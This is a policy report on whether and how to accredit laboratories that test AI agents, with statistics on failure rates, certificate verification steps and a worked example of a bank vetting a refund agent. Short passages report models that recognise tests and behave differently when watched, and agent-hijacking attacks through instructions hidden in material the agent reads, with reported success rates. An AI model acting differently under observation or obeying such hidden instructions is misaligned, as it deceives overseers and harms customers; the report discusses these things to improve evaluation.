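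Its preferred alternative is for companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own high-risk systems. Companies should do both. But a buyer who distrusts a developer's opinion of its own model has the same reason to distrust the developer's impact assessment, so this would leave the question of outside checks unanswered.

Capture, in which an industry gains control of the people meant to check it, is a danger with or without licences. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, career paths and views about which AI risks matter. Under the accord, developers can hire people from this circle. Under a licensing law, the same people might write the criteria, which could make it harder for newcomers with different views to get a licence. California guarantees engineers from AI companies a place in its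 working groups, while the agency only has to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate".

On balance, states know enough to license evaluators on some criteria now. Even without a mature science of AI evaluation, an official can check who owns an IVO, whether it also sells consulting to the developer, who its experts are and how it protects confidential data. States should wait to approve particular tests, or let approvals expire after about a year, because a poor government-approved test would be hard to remove once companies had paid for it. California's agency will have to publish a notice that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. It should add that designating an IVO does not endorse the IVO's tests either.

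## Whether tests of AI agents are good enough to accredit

California's agency can check who owns an evaluator without knowing whether the evaluator's tests work. But under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, an accreditation body's assessors must judge the tests themselves.

A laboratory applies for accreditation for particular tests and methods, according to *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from IAS, an American accreditation body. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for iBeta, a Colorado laboratory that tests biometric systems, attests to its competence only "for a defined scope". So a laboratory could apply for accreditation to measure one narrow thing about AI agents, such as how often a customer-service agent pays a refund that its rules forbid. It would have to show that its method measures this, that the results are repeatable within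 a stated uncertainty, and that it gets similar results to other competent laboratories.

### Validated methods

A laboratory that uses a published standard method as intended only has to show that it can carry out the method properly. A laboratory that invents a method must also validate it by producing evidence that the method suits its purpose. Chemists with a new test for lead in paint can add a known amount of lead to a clean sample and see whether the test finds it.

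Agent testers have few standard methods. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists published procedures for assessing the accuracy of classifiers, the robustness of neural networks and image recognition, and fairness, but none of these concerns agents that use tools. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for testing generative AI with benchmarks and deliberate attacks. The standard is meant to make results reproducible and comparable, but Singapore proposed it only in April 2026, and ISO standards usually take several years to develop.

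Until then, most laboratories would have to validate their own tests, and a test that looks sensible can be badly wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that a well-known test of customer-service agents counted empty replies as successes. In some tasks the correct outcome was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed. An assessor could catch such mistakes by asking the laboratory to run its test on a deliberately useless agent.

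It is much harder to show that a good score predicts good behaviour in use. A laboratory would need vendors' records of real failures, which vendors have little reason to share.

Researchers also reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some models behave differently when they do. ISO/IEC 17025 has no specific rule for this because testing a material such as paint does not change how much lead it contains. The closest parallel is the announced factory visit, where managers prepare for the auditor. A laboratory can partly check for the problem by comparing its test results with a sample of real conversations, if the vendor and its customers allow it.

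### Repeatable results and stated uncertainty

An agent can refuse a forbidden refund in one test and pay it in the next, because models usually choose their words partly at random. An agent that pays once in every 50 attempts would pass a single test 98% of the time and ten tests in a row 82% of the time. This does not rule out accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows results to vary as long as the laboratory identifies the causes and evaluates the uncertainty. A laboratory that cannot calculate the uncertainty rigorously may estimate it from theory or experience.

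Random variation between runs is easy to handle because the laboratory can repeat the test and report a range. If an agent fails 100 of 5,000 tests, its failure rate is 2%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points. The choice of attacks can affect the result far more. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, described attempts to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in the material it read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which the institute developed with its British counterpart, worked 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Two laboratories that each follow their own procedures correctly could therefore give a buyer opposite impressions of the same agent.

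Anthropic's engineers reported in early 2026 that changing only the computing resources available to an agent moved its score on a coding test by up to six percentage points. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models for qualities such as consistency between runs and robustness to changed conditions, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while the models' abilities had grown. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory should measure consistency rather than infer it from a high average score.

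An honest laboratory would report the margin of error due to chance and list the attacks, the number of attempts, the exact prompt, the tools and the computing setup. A failure rate of "2%, give or take 0.4" is accurate for one set of attacks but is almost no guide to how the agent would respond to cleverer attacks.

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a decision rule when a laboratory declares a pass or a fail. Suppose the upper limit is 2% and the laboratory measures 1.8%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. The agent passes if only the measured value must be below the limit, but not if the whole range must be. To interpret a pass, a buyer needs to know which rule the laboratory used.

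### Several laboratories, one agent

ISO/IEC 17043 sets the rules for organisers of proficiency tests, which compare several laboratories' results on the same item. NMSU's *Commitment to Quality* describes how a university food laboratory in New Mexico takes part in such tests for its microbiology. Organisers commonly turn each result into a z-score, which is its difference from the accepted value divided by the spread they consider acceptable. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 normally requires the laboratory to find out what went wrong.

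Suppose two laboratories each test the same refund agent 1,000 times, and one reports 12 failures while the other reports 31. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The second laboratory may have used better attacks or counted more things as failures. If nobody compared the two results, nobody would investigate the difference, and vendors would have a good reason to hire the first laboratory because it reports fewer failures.

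Software is in one way a better test item than food, because an organiser can send every laboratory an identical copy. But ISO/IEC 17043 also requires the item to stay stable during the exercise, and a model running on its developer's servers can change without notice. The organiser would need the developer to freeze a version.

The organiser also needs to know the right answer. It could build an agent with, say, 20 planted weaknesses and count how many each laboratory finds. This would work even for open-ended attacks, where laboratories use different methods, but it would test only whether they can find the kinds of weakness the organiser thought of.

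Government AI institutes from several countries came close to this in a joint exercise on agents published in July 2025. They ran common tests for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, but their main aim was to understand problems with the testing methods. An accreditation body would need a regular exercise that each laboratory could pass or fail.

### Worked example: 5,000 tests without a failure

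Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 independent tests on a customer-service agent and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^5,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/5,000, so the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.06%.

If the agent handles 200,000 conversations a day, this result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 120 failures a day. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

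| Result | 95% upper bound | Failures a day it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 5,000 tests | 0.06% | 120 |
| One failure in 5,000 | 0.095% | 190 |
| No failures recorded in 5,000, but the grading software misses half of all failures | 0.12% | 240 |
| No failures in 500 scenarios, each reworded ten times, if all ten versions pass or fail together | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| No failures in 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |
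| No failures in 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

In the fourth row the rewordings add nothing, so the bound is the same as for 500 tests.

The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real conversations include an attachment with hidden instructions, the agent obeys the instructions in half of those conversations, and the laboratory never tested attachments. The agent would then fail 1,000 times a day, more than eight times the supposed maximum, despite having passed every test.

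A vendor can also invalidate the calculation by accident. If the agent fails 30 of the 5,000 tests and the vendor fixes those faults and repeats the same tests, a clean result shows mainly that the fixes worked. The laboratory needs new tests to find out how the agent handles other conversations.

The calculation does not apply to attackers, because they don't choose their messages at random. An attacker can try thousands of messages and reuse the one that works. For attacks, a buyer learns more from how long skilled people tried to attack the agent and what they achieved than from a failure rate.

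### When the model, prompt, tools or permissions change

A test result applies to the agent the laboratory tested. Kalkar and colleagues propose that each evaluation record list the version, components, permitted and excluded uses, external tools, and anything the evaluators left out. They would not let a finding extend to a developer, a family of models or a brand.

Changing the model can alter almost any behaviour, but smaller changes matter too. A new line in the prompt telling the agent to be generous to unhappy customers may increase forbidden refunds. Giving the agent access to email gives strangers a new way to send it instructions. Raising its refund limit from $500 to $5,000 may make each failure ten times as expensive, even if the failure rate stays the same.

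A certifier can let certificates expire on a fixed date, retest the agent whenever it changes, or monitor it continuously. Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.01% of its 200,000 daily conversations, or 20 times a day. Just after certification, the vendor switches to a model that fails in 0.1% of them, or 200 times a day.

| Arrangement | When someone would probably notice | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|
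| The certificate expires after a year, with no other check | After a year | 73,000 |
| The certifier runs 5,000 tests every quarter | After three months | About 18,000 |
| The certifier runs 5,000 tests before any change goes live | Before release | None |
| Staff read 500 random conversations a day and raise an alarm at the third failure | After six days on average | About 1,200 |

Retesting on change looks best here, since 5,000 realistic tests would have a 99% chance of exposing the worse model. But a rule that allowed no failures would also reject the old, better model 39% of the time, so the certifier would need more tests or a rule that allowed some failures. The certifier would also need to know that the model had changed. Vendors may not report small changes, and a model's developer may update it without telling the vendor.

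Continuous monitoring catches changes that nobody declared, including changes in what customers ask, but only after some customers have suffered. It also depends on reviewers recognising failures. Fixed expiry is the weakest protection but needs the least cooperation, since a certificate runs out even if the vendor reports nothing.

A sensible certificate would use all three, with a short expiry date as the fallback. It would also need a list of changes that require new tests, like the one AIUC has proposed, because retesting after trivial changes such as spelling corrections would be wasteful. Common Criteria already works somewhat like this. A vendor submits an analysis of what it changed, and the certification body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change or require another evaluation for a major one. Agents change far more often than products such as firewalls, so the analysis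 would have to take hours rather than weeks.

### Research on auditing whole systems

A new tool can make an agent dangerous even if its model stays the same, so a laboratory has to test the whole system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the August 2026 review cited earlier, screened 4,259 documents for research on audits of whole systems and kept 58 that examined how an AI system's parts work together or with their surroundings.

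Those 58 documents proposed or used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 different qualities. Technical performance appeared in 69% of the documents, but compatibility between components in only about 10%. Some documents confused the model with the system. One study was presented as an audit of systems for recognising skin cancer but measured only the models' accuracy. The review also cites earlier research in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

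An accreditation body would not find a settled method for testing agents in this research. Only 29% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. However, the search ended in November 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and it covered mainly academic databases. Commercial testers may have better methods that they have not published. They could show these to an accreditation body in confidence, and applying for accreditation would give them a reason to.

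### Britain's choice of people over laboratories

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), considers how to improve AI testing firms. More than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in Britain, which covers testing, auditing and advice, and the sector employed an estimated 12,500 people. The department found the quality of their services unclear. It cited a report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI might use measures that could cause harm.

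The department compared three measures that government could support to raise quality: professional certification or registration for individual assessors, quality marks for particular processes such as a bias audit, and accreditation for firms. It preferred to start with individuals, and thought the market was not yet mature enough to benefit fully from the other two.

It objected to certifying processes because best practice was still emerging, so a quality mark might imply a consensus that did not exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods. It cited a shortage of suitable standards and the wide variety of services as obstacles to accreditation. It suggested that the most feasible accredited option for now might be to certify the assurance firms' own management systems. That would be useful for showing that a testing firm was well organised, but would not show that its tests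 worked.

Professional certification usually involves training in a subject. In registration, an authority checks a person's existing skills and experience against professional standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also lists codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices as marks of a profession. Supporting testers first has an advantage in a field where methods change every few months, because a well-trained tester can abandon a bad test sooner than a standards committee can. But a registered tester who uses an invalid test will still get the wrong answer.

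In June 2026 the government announced a consortium to build the AI assurance profession. It is led by BCS, the professional body for computing, whose *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the members include UKAS, BSI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients. It still has to consider whether practitioners should be certified or registered. According to the roadmap, BCS had already called for registration, so it is not neutral on that question.

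techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) expects any future professional certification to start with AI auditing. The trade association's *One year on* reports that the code, the skills framework and the work on access to information were all still in progress a year after the roadmap.

### Who accredits AI testers

NIST, the American standards agency, appears to have no accreditation programme for laboratories that test AI agents. Its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, tests models and does not assess laboratories. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer their models for tests on previously unseen data. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

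NIST accredits laboratories in other fields. Its *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* says that it creates programmes, each with specific standards and methods, in response to requests and demonstrated need. Agent testers could request a programme, but they would have to bring methods that NIST's assessors could check.

Biometrics already has accredited testing and an international standard for it. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that the French accreditation body COFRAC accredited a laboratory that tests biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. Laboratories that try to fool a face scanner with photographs and masks can follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that requires them to report results separately for each kind of fake. Agent testers could copy that rule, because an average over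 easy and hard attacks can hide one that nearly always works.

Accreditation bodies have worked on AI mainly under other standards, as UKAS did when it accredited BSI to certify AI management systems. In June 2026 ANAB accredited a laboratory at the chip company NVIDIA that inspects robots and other physical AI systems, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). Although the facility is called a lab, ANAB used ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection, which leaves more room for professional judgement than a standard for measurements. The laboratory serves companies that build with NVIDIA's Halos technology. NVIDIA benefits when those companies succeed, so buyers have reason to ask how ANAB judged the laboratory's impartiality.

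Singapore has gone furthest towards accrediting testers of AI applications. A minister announced its scheme on 18 May 2026, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, runs the scheme and has since announced the first accredited firms. The national accreditation body, a separate organisation, has accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 since February 2025.

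Under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as Singapore's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also checks the firm's finances, capacity, track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. The last criterion has more to do with economic policy than with competence. The published criteria do not require ISO/IEC 17025, so "accredited" means something different here than on iBeta's certificate.

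The scheme's accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a documented scope. The foundation warns that an assessment does not cover later changes to the AI system, or risks that arise when the system works with other companies' software. These exclusions leave out much of what makes an agent risky. The foundation charges no fees, so it does not depend on the firms it approves for income, but it does offer to introduce them to customers, and a bad firm on its list would hurt its reputation.

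### Accredit now or wait for better methods

Firms already sell AI tests, and buyers rely on them. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October BSI added a scheme on the performance of language models. This trade will continue even if accreditation waits for the science of testing to mature. Accreditation would at least make testers write down their methods, estimate their uncertainty and compare their results with those of rivals. Few laboratories will pay for a proficiency test that nobody requires, so without accreditation, the evidence that would justify it may never appear.

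An early scheme can also start with modest requirements and raise them later. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, argued that start-ups could bring better techniques and that overly strict requirements would stifle them. Singapore's yearly renewals let the foundation change its requirements without withdrawing anyone's accreditation before it expires.

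Forensic science offers a strong reason for caution. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers reviewed methods that courts had accepted for decades, such as matching bite marks to a suspect's teeth. They found that bite-mark analysis lacked scientific validity, and concluded that accreditation, proficiency tests and codes of ethics could not replace evidence that a method works. A laboratory can carefully follow a method that doesn't work, and accreditation would then give a jury even less reason to doubt the result. A company buying an AI agent tested by an accredited laboratory is in much the same position as that jury.

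Accreditation bodies could reasonably start now with narrow, repeatable tests, such as one that measures how often an agent issues forbidden refunds under a published set of attacks. Before being accredited, each laboratory should have to find planted weaknesses in a proficiency test, and its accreditation should lapse when the attacks become obsolete. Open-ended attacks by experts fit better under the inspection standard. The inspection report should include the experts' names and how long they tried. No accreditation body should yet approve a laboratory for "AI agent safety", because nobody has validated a test for that.

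## Checking an AI agent's certificate step by step

A company choosing an AI agent today has to work with the certificates already on the market. The first checks below are quick and can settle the matter, for example by showing that a certificate has expired. The later checks need documents that only the vendor has. A regulator can follow the same order, and can often demand documents that a buyer has to negotiate for.

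| Check | Where to look | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the certificate cover? | The certificate and, for ISO/IEC 42001, the statement of applicability | Whether the vendor will supply the same version |
| 2. Is it live? | IAF CertSearch or UKAS CertCheck for management systems, and AIUC or the STAR Registry for AIUC-1 | Whether the company still does what the certifier saw |
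| 3. Who issued it? | The certificate or signed report | How good the issuer is |
| 4. Is the issuer accredited for this standard? | The accreditation body's directory | How carefully the issuer did this audit |
| 5. Do other countries' accreditation bodies recognise that body in this field? | Global ACI's lists of signatories and scopes, and EA's list for Europe | Whether they have watched it assess an AI certifier |
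| 6. Does the law require an approved assessor? | The law itself, then NANDO for EU notified bodies | Whether the assessor examined this agent |
| 7. Who paid, who chose and who advised? | The vendor's written answers | Anything the vendor conceals |
| 8. What did the tests find? | The full test report | How the agent handles situations nobody tested |
| 9. What triggers a new test or withdrawal? | The scheme's rules and the sales contract | Whether the vendor will report changes |

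### What the certificate covers, and whether it is live

The buyer should compare the company name, product, version, permitted uses and exclusions on the certificate with those in the draft contract. A vendor's American parent may hold the certificate while an Irish subsidiary signs the contract. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that an AIUC-1 audit covered. If the scope is just "the agent", the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

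IAF CertSearch is the main worldwide register of management-system certificates. IAF's members agreed in principle in 2025 to transfer it to Global ACI, so its name and address may change. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs buyers to it under the IAF name. According to NSF's *What You Need to Know About IAF CertSearch*, a search by company or certificate number can confirm that the certificate is valid, that the certifier is accredited and that the accreditation body is a signatory. The results also include suspended, withdrawn and expired certificates, so the buyer has to check the status of any certificate the search finds.

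A certificate may be genuine even if the search finds nothing. IAF CertSearch's *Manual Search by Certificate Number* explains that the certifier may not have added it yet, or that the company's name may be confidential. UKAS told its certifiers to upload their certificates by 26 October 2024, but the German accreditation body DAkkS does not enforce that rule. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that publishing certificate data there may break confidentiality rules, and classes ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as particularly sensitive. A German certificate's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence of fraud.

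IAF limits the database to management systems, so AIUC-1 certificates and SOC 2 reports will not appear in it. UKAS CertCheck is a similar free database for certificates issued under UKAS accreditation. It also began with management systems, although UKAS (2022) planned to add products and people. If a search in either database finds nothing, a buyer should search for a certificate known to be valid to check that the search works before drawing any conclusion.

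The next step is to ask the certifier directly, using the contact details in the accreditation body's directory, because a forger could print a false telephone number on the certificate. It also helps to give the certificate number, because DAkkS allows certifiers to agree with clients that anyone who has the number has a legitimate reason to ask.

A buyer can check for AIUC-1 in the STAR Registry, the Cloud Security Alliance's public list of cloud and AI providers. Companies already in the registry can add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Adding it is optional, so a buyer who finds no mark should ask AIUC. The date on an entry may not be the date when the mark was added. *Listings for Fieldguide, Inc* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) shows the mark with "Listed Since: 2026-04-13", which cannot be when it was added,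 because the alliance only announced the mark at the end of June.

Other entries in the registry involve much less checking. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, Level 1 is a self-assessment with no third-party audit. A vendor can add a "Valid-AI-ted" badge after software validates its answers. A STAR listing may therefore mean only that the vendor filled in a questionnaire.

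### The issuer and its accreditation

The issuer is whoever signed the certificate or report, and may not be the best-known firm in the vendor's announcement. For a SOC 2 report, the issuer should be a licensed accounting firm. CPAverify, a free database of American accountants' licences, covers most states, and the AICPA's public file contains peer review results for some firms. Neither shows whether the firm did this examination well.

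For other certificates, the buyer should find the issuer in the accreditation body's directory and open its schedule, which lists what the accreditation covers. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for AUVA Certification, a small British certifier, runs to 11 pages and names each standard, starting with ISO 9001 for quality management. The buyer should check that the issuer's schedule names ISO/IEC 42001, because an accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 could cover only certification to other standards.

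If the certificate is early, the buyer should also ask whether the certifier has moved to the final text of ISO/IEC 42006. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first AI certifier, according to IAF (2025).

The buyer should then check that the accreditation body is itself recognised for this field. *Global ACI Multilateral Recognition Arrangements (MRA)*, from the Japanese accreditation body IAJapan, lists IAJapan's recognition for calibration, testing, reference materials and product certification, but not for management systems. It also points to Global ACI's online lists of signatories and scopes, where the buyer should make this check.

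Recognition within a field has two levels. According to IAF's *Scopes*, certificates under a main scope, such as management-system certification in general, are "equally reliable" because the certifiers follow the same standard. Certificates under a sub-scope are "equivalent" because the certified companies also meet the same standard. IAF's last list had a sub-scope for information security but none for AI management systems. The Asia-Pacific group's arrangement includes them, according to APAC (2026), but ANAB does not list them among its own recognised sub-scopes.

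An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under ANAB's accreditation therefore has the general recognition but apparently not the specific one. That is reasonable for a new standard and no reason to reject the certificate. But Global ACI also offers its model clause for procurement documents, and in a tender, a strict reading of "relevant standard and scope" could exclude nearly every vendor. A buyer who copies the clause should add that recognition for management systems in general is enough.

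### Legal status

NANDO matters only if EU law requires a notified body, which it doesn't for most agents. The Commission has moved the database into its Single Market Compliance Space, so some older links may no longer work. *NANDO Database*, an unofficial guide for medical devices, explains how to search by choosing the law, finding the body and opening its entry to see what it may assess. For an AI system covered by the AI Act's own procedure, the buyer chooses the AI Act. A body that may assess lifts has no authority to assess facial recognition unless its entry also includes it.

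In the United States, the state agency that appoints a certifier should be able to confirm the appointment. California still has to write its criteria for independent verification organizations, so any firm that already advertises a designation from the state is making a false claim.

### Questions for the vendor

The vendor almost certainly chose and paid the certifier, so the buyer learns more by asking which other certifiers the vendor approached and whether any refused. The buyer should also ask who helped the vendor prepare and whether that adviser has a financial relationship with the certifier. If the vendor promises in the contract that its answers are true, it will be liable for a false one.

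Some vendors publish test figures. ElevenLabs's *What is AIUC-1* reports that the company's voice agents underwent 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. An even split would give each category about 417 tests. Even if a category had no failures in that many tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. A buyer who cares mostly about leaks of personal data needs the results for that category, the attacks used and the configuration tested.

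The buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly test results because, according to Fin, an AIUC-1 certificate is valid only while the quarterly tests continue. Changes between tests are harder to track. Fini's *What is the AIUC-1 standard* notes that even an out-of-date help article can change an agent's behaviour without any new code, so a contract that requires new tests only after a "software release" is too narrow.

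### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Only the scheme owner has "accredited" the auditor | Has any outside body assessed the scheme's certifier? |
| The accreditation is for a different standard | Where does this standard appear on the schedule? |
| The accreditation body is outside the recognition arrangement | Who has evaluated it, and does another agreement cover it? |
| A logo appears without a certificate number | What are the number, the scope and the expiry date? |
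| The vendor presents a company certificate as a product certificate | Which document covers the agent itself? |

A vendor that can't supply a certificate number within a day or two probably has no certificate. The other signs can have innocent explanations. BSI, for example, advertises its three ISO/IEC 42001 accreditations as a reason to choose it for AIUC-1 audits. The accreditations are real, and experience with one AI standard may well help with another, but the accreditation bodies didn't assess BSI's AIUC-1 work when they granted them.

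An accreditation body outside Global ACI may also be reputable. DAkkS attended Global ACI's meetings in April 2026 only as an observer, according to DAkkS (2026). It had announced that it intended to join but wanted the organisation's statutes changed first, and a German ministry had the final decision. A buyer who relied only on Global ACI's list that spring could have rejected certificates backed by Germany's national accreditation body. Checking EA's list of European signatories would have corrected the mistake.

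A genuine certificate may lack the old IAF mark, because UKAS lets its certifiers use that mark only for work within UKAS's own recognised scope. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* forbids use of the new Global ACI mark before its formal launch, which DAkkS expected no earlier than October 2026. A certificate issued in spring 2026 with the new mark would therefore justify a call to the certifier.

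### A bank with three documents

Suppose that in December 2026 a vendor offers a Dutch bank a customer-service agent that answers questions by chat, blocks lost cards and refunds fees of up to €200. The vendor sends the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

The bank finds the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate marked as active in CertSearch. The certifier's schedule includes the standard, and the certificate covers the office where engineers build the agent. This is good evidence that the vendor has a working system for managing AI risks. But when the bank asks for the risk assessment behind the refund feature, it learns that the vendor accepted the risk of wrongful refunds for an online shop with a €20 limit. IAF's account of the Canadian pilot calls ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" and recommends adding testable criteria in higher-risk settings,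 so the bank will have to write its own criteria.

AIUC confirms that its certificate is live. The latest quarterly tests in September covered a version that could answer questions and block cards but not pay refunds. The vendor switched to a new model in October. The tests are useful evidence about the old version, but nobody outside the vendor has tested the version it now offers.

The SOC 2 report covers security and confidentiality for the year to 30 June. The accountants gave a favourable opinion but noted one exception, in which two former employees kept their access for nine days. The report leaves out the vendor's cloud provider. It also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of bank staff who leave. The vendor offers a letter stating that nothing important has changed since June, but the accountants did not examine it.

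| What the bank needs to know | Best evidence | What is missing | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor manages AI risks | ISO/IEC 42001 | A risk assessment suited to a bank | A new assessment, which the bank approves |
| The vendor protects customers' data | SOC 2 | The cloud provider, and the months since June | The provider's own report, a new SOC 2 report each year and prompt notice of breaches |
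| The agent resists attacks | AIUC-1 tests from September | The new model and the refund tool | Two weeks of attacks by independent experts on the exact version |
| The agent pays only refunds that the rules allow | None | Any measurement | Realistic refund requests, in Dutch |
| Someone will pay for losses | None | A promise to the bank | An indemnity, and insurance that supports it |

The last row needs attention because AIUC-1 certificates can come with insurance. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, a coding company, received a certification underwritten by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The bank should read the policy itself, including its exclusions and limit, and find out whether it could claim directly.

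For refunds, the bank can work out how much testing it needs. It expects 400 refund requests a day. If the agent handles 3,000 realistic test requests without a wrongful payment, the true error rate is probably no higher than 0.1%, or about 146 wrongful refunds a year. At €200 each, they would cost at most €29,200, which the bank may find acceptable.

That figure does not cover fraudsters, but the bank can limit the damage they do by setting its own payment system to block the agent's refunds once they reach a daily total. Staff would then have to approve any more. If ordinary refunds come to about €6,000 a day, a limit of €10,000 would leave room for busy days and cap what fraudsters could take before someone noticed. The limit works even if every test of the agent was poor.

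The contract should require ten working days' notice before the vendor changes the model, prompt, tools or permissions, and give the bank the right to repeat its tests and keep the old version in the meantime. Urgent security fixes can go live at once, with tests afterwards. The vendor should also report within two days if a certificate lapses or is suspended, and the bank should then be able to switch off the agent without paying a penalty. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU law on banks' technology suppliers, the bank remains responsible for meeting its obligations whatever certificates the vendor holds. For critical or important functions, the Act also requires the contract to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

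The AI Act does not require a notified body for this agent. It still would not if the bank later let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness, even though that is a high-risk use.

Once the new model has withstood the experts' attacks, the bank could reasonably start by letting the agent answer questions and block cards, then add refunds after the 3,000 requests. If the vendor won't agree to give notice of model changes, the bank should decline the agent, because the test results could stop applying without the bank knowing.
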